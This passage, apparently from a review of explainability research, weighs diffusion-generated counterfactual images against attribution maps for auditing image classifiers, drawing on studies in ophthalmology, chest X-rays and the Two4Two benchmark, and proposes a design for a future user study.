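In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for disease. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The difference was not significant, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial one. The test also used only generated photographs that more than five people had mistaken for real in the first test, so the 78% may not apply to a typical image from the generator.

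Even perfect scores on both tests wouldn't show that the images explain the classifier, because neither test required ophthalmologists to identify what the classifier was using. Suppose a classifier responds only to the overall brightness of the photograph, not to small haemorrhages. A diffusion model trained on photographs of diseased retinas might darken the picture and also add convincing haemorrhages. Ophthalmologists would find the result realistic and correctly grade it as diseased, but they would be wrong about why the classifier's decision changed.

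When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. To get clear lesions, the researchers used DVCE, which also relies on a second, adversarially robust classifier. The second classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and diseased images) of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. The lesions that impressed the ophthalmologists therefore depended partly on the second classifier. The faint changes may have explained the ordinary classifier more faithfully, though they might also have been adversarial.

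Realism is a sensible goal for images used to train doctors and educate patients, as Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest for theirs, because these people need to see what the disease looks like. For an audit, realism is better as a preliminary check. It makes the test images more trustworthy, but the evidence about a classifier comes from running it on them. In *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on a tool that adds diseases to chest X-rays, radiologists first reviewed the edited X-rays, and the researchers removed those that looked unrealistic or showed an unintended disease. The researchers then ran several classifiers on the remaining pairs of original and edited X-rays to see which predictions changed, and used saliency maps to check whether the added disease was responsible.

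### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared modern diffusion counterfactuals with attribution maps by asking people to find known biases in a classifier. The closest is probably *Explaining in Diffusion*, from December 2024, which compares its diffusion edits with Grad-CAM in a user study. Its participants had to name the attribute that an explanation highlighted, which they could do perfectly even if the classifier didn't use that attribute. The task therefore tests how clear an explanation is, not whether it helps people understand the classifier.

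*DEXTER* (2025) is one of several recent studies that each cover part of the problem. In it, 100 online workers judged explanations from a method that uses a diffusion model to visualise what a classifier responds to. One part of the study used a known bias. The researchers trained one version of a classifier with a gender bias and another without it, and the workers judged written reports about the bias. The other part used images, but these were new pictures rather than altered versions of a particular photograph. The study compared *DEXTER* with a similar generative method, not with attribution maps.

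*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explored how 24 people used explanations of a bird classifier, including counterfactuals they could edit themselves. The researchers used mock-up explanations to control what each person saw. This is a reasonable way to study interface design, but it can't show whether a real generator's output would help or mislead people. All the participants had an academic or research affiliation.

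Studies of attribution maps are much more common than studies of counterfactual images, at least in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that 37 of the studies it covered (72.5%) used attribution methods. Clinicians generally rated the maps as understandable and trustworthy. The more rigorous studies were less favourable. In one with 35 neurosurgeons, diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when the surgeons saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

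Two4Two showed a similar pattern, in that seeing only the classifier's outputs was almost as useful as seeing counterfactuals. Any new comparison should therefore include a group that sees only the outputs, as well as groups with maps and counterfactuals. Two4Two would be a good place to start, because its biases are known and overlap in the image, and researchers could train a diffusion model on as many images as they needed. To avoid the leak, people could study the explanations first and then predict the classifier's output on new images without them. Such a study need not be expensive, since Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new kind of explanation with their sorted images would cost about £1,400.
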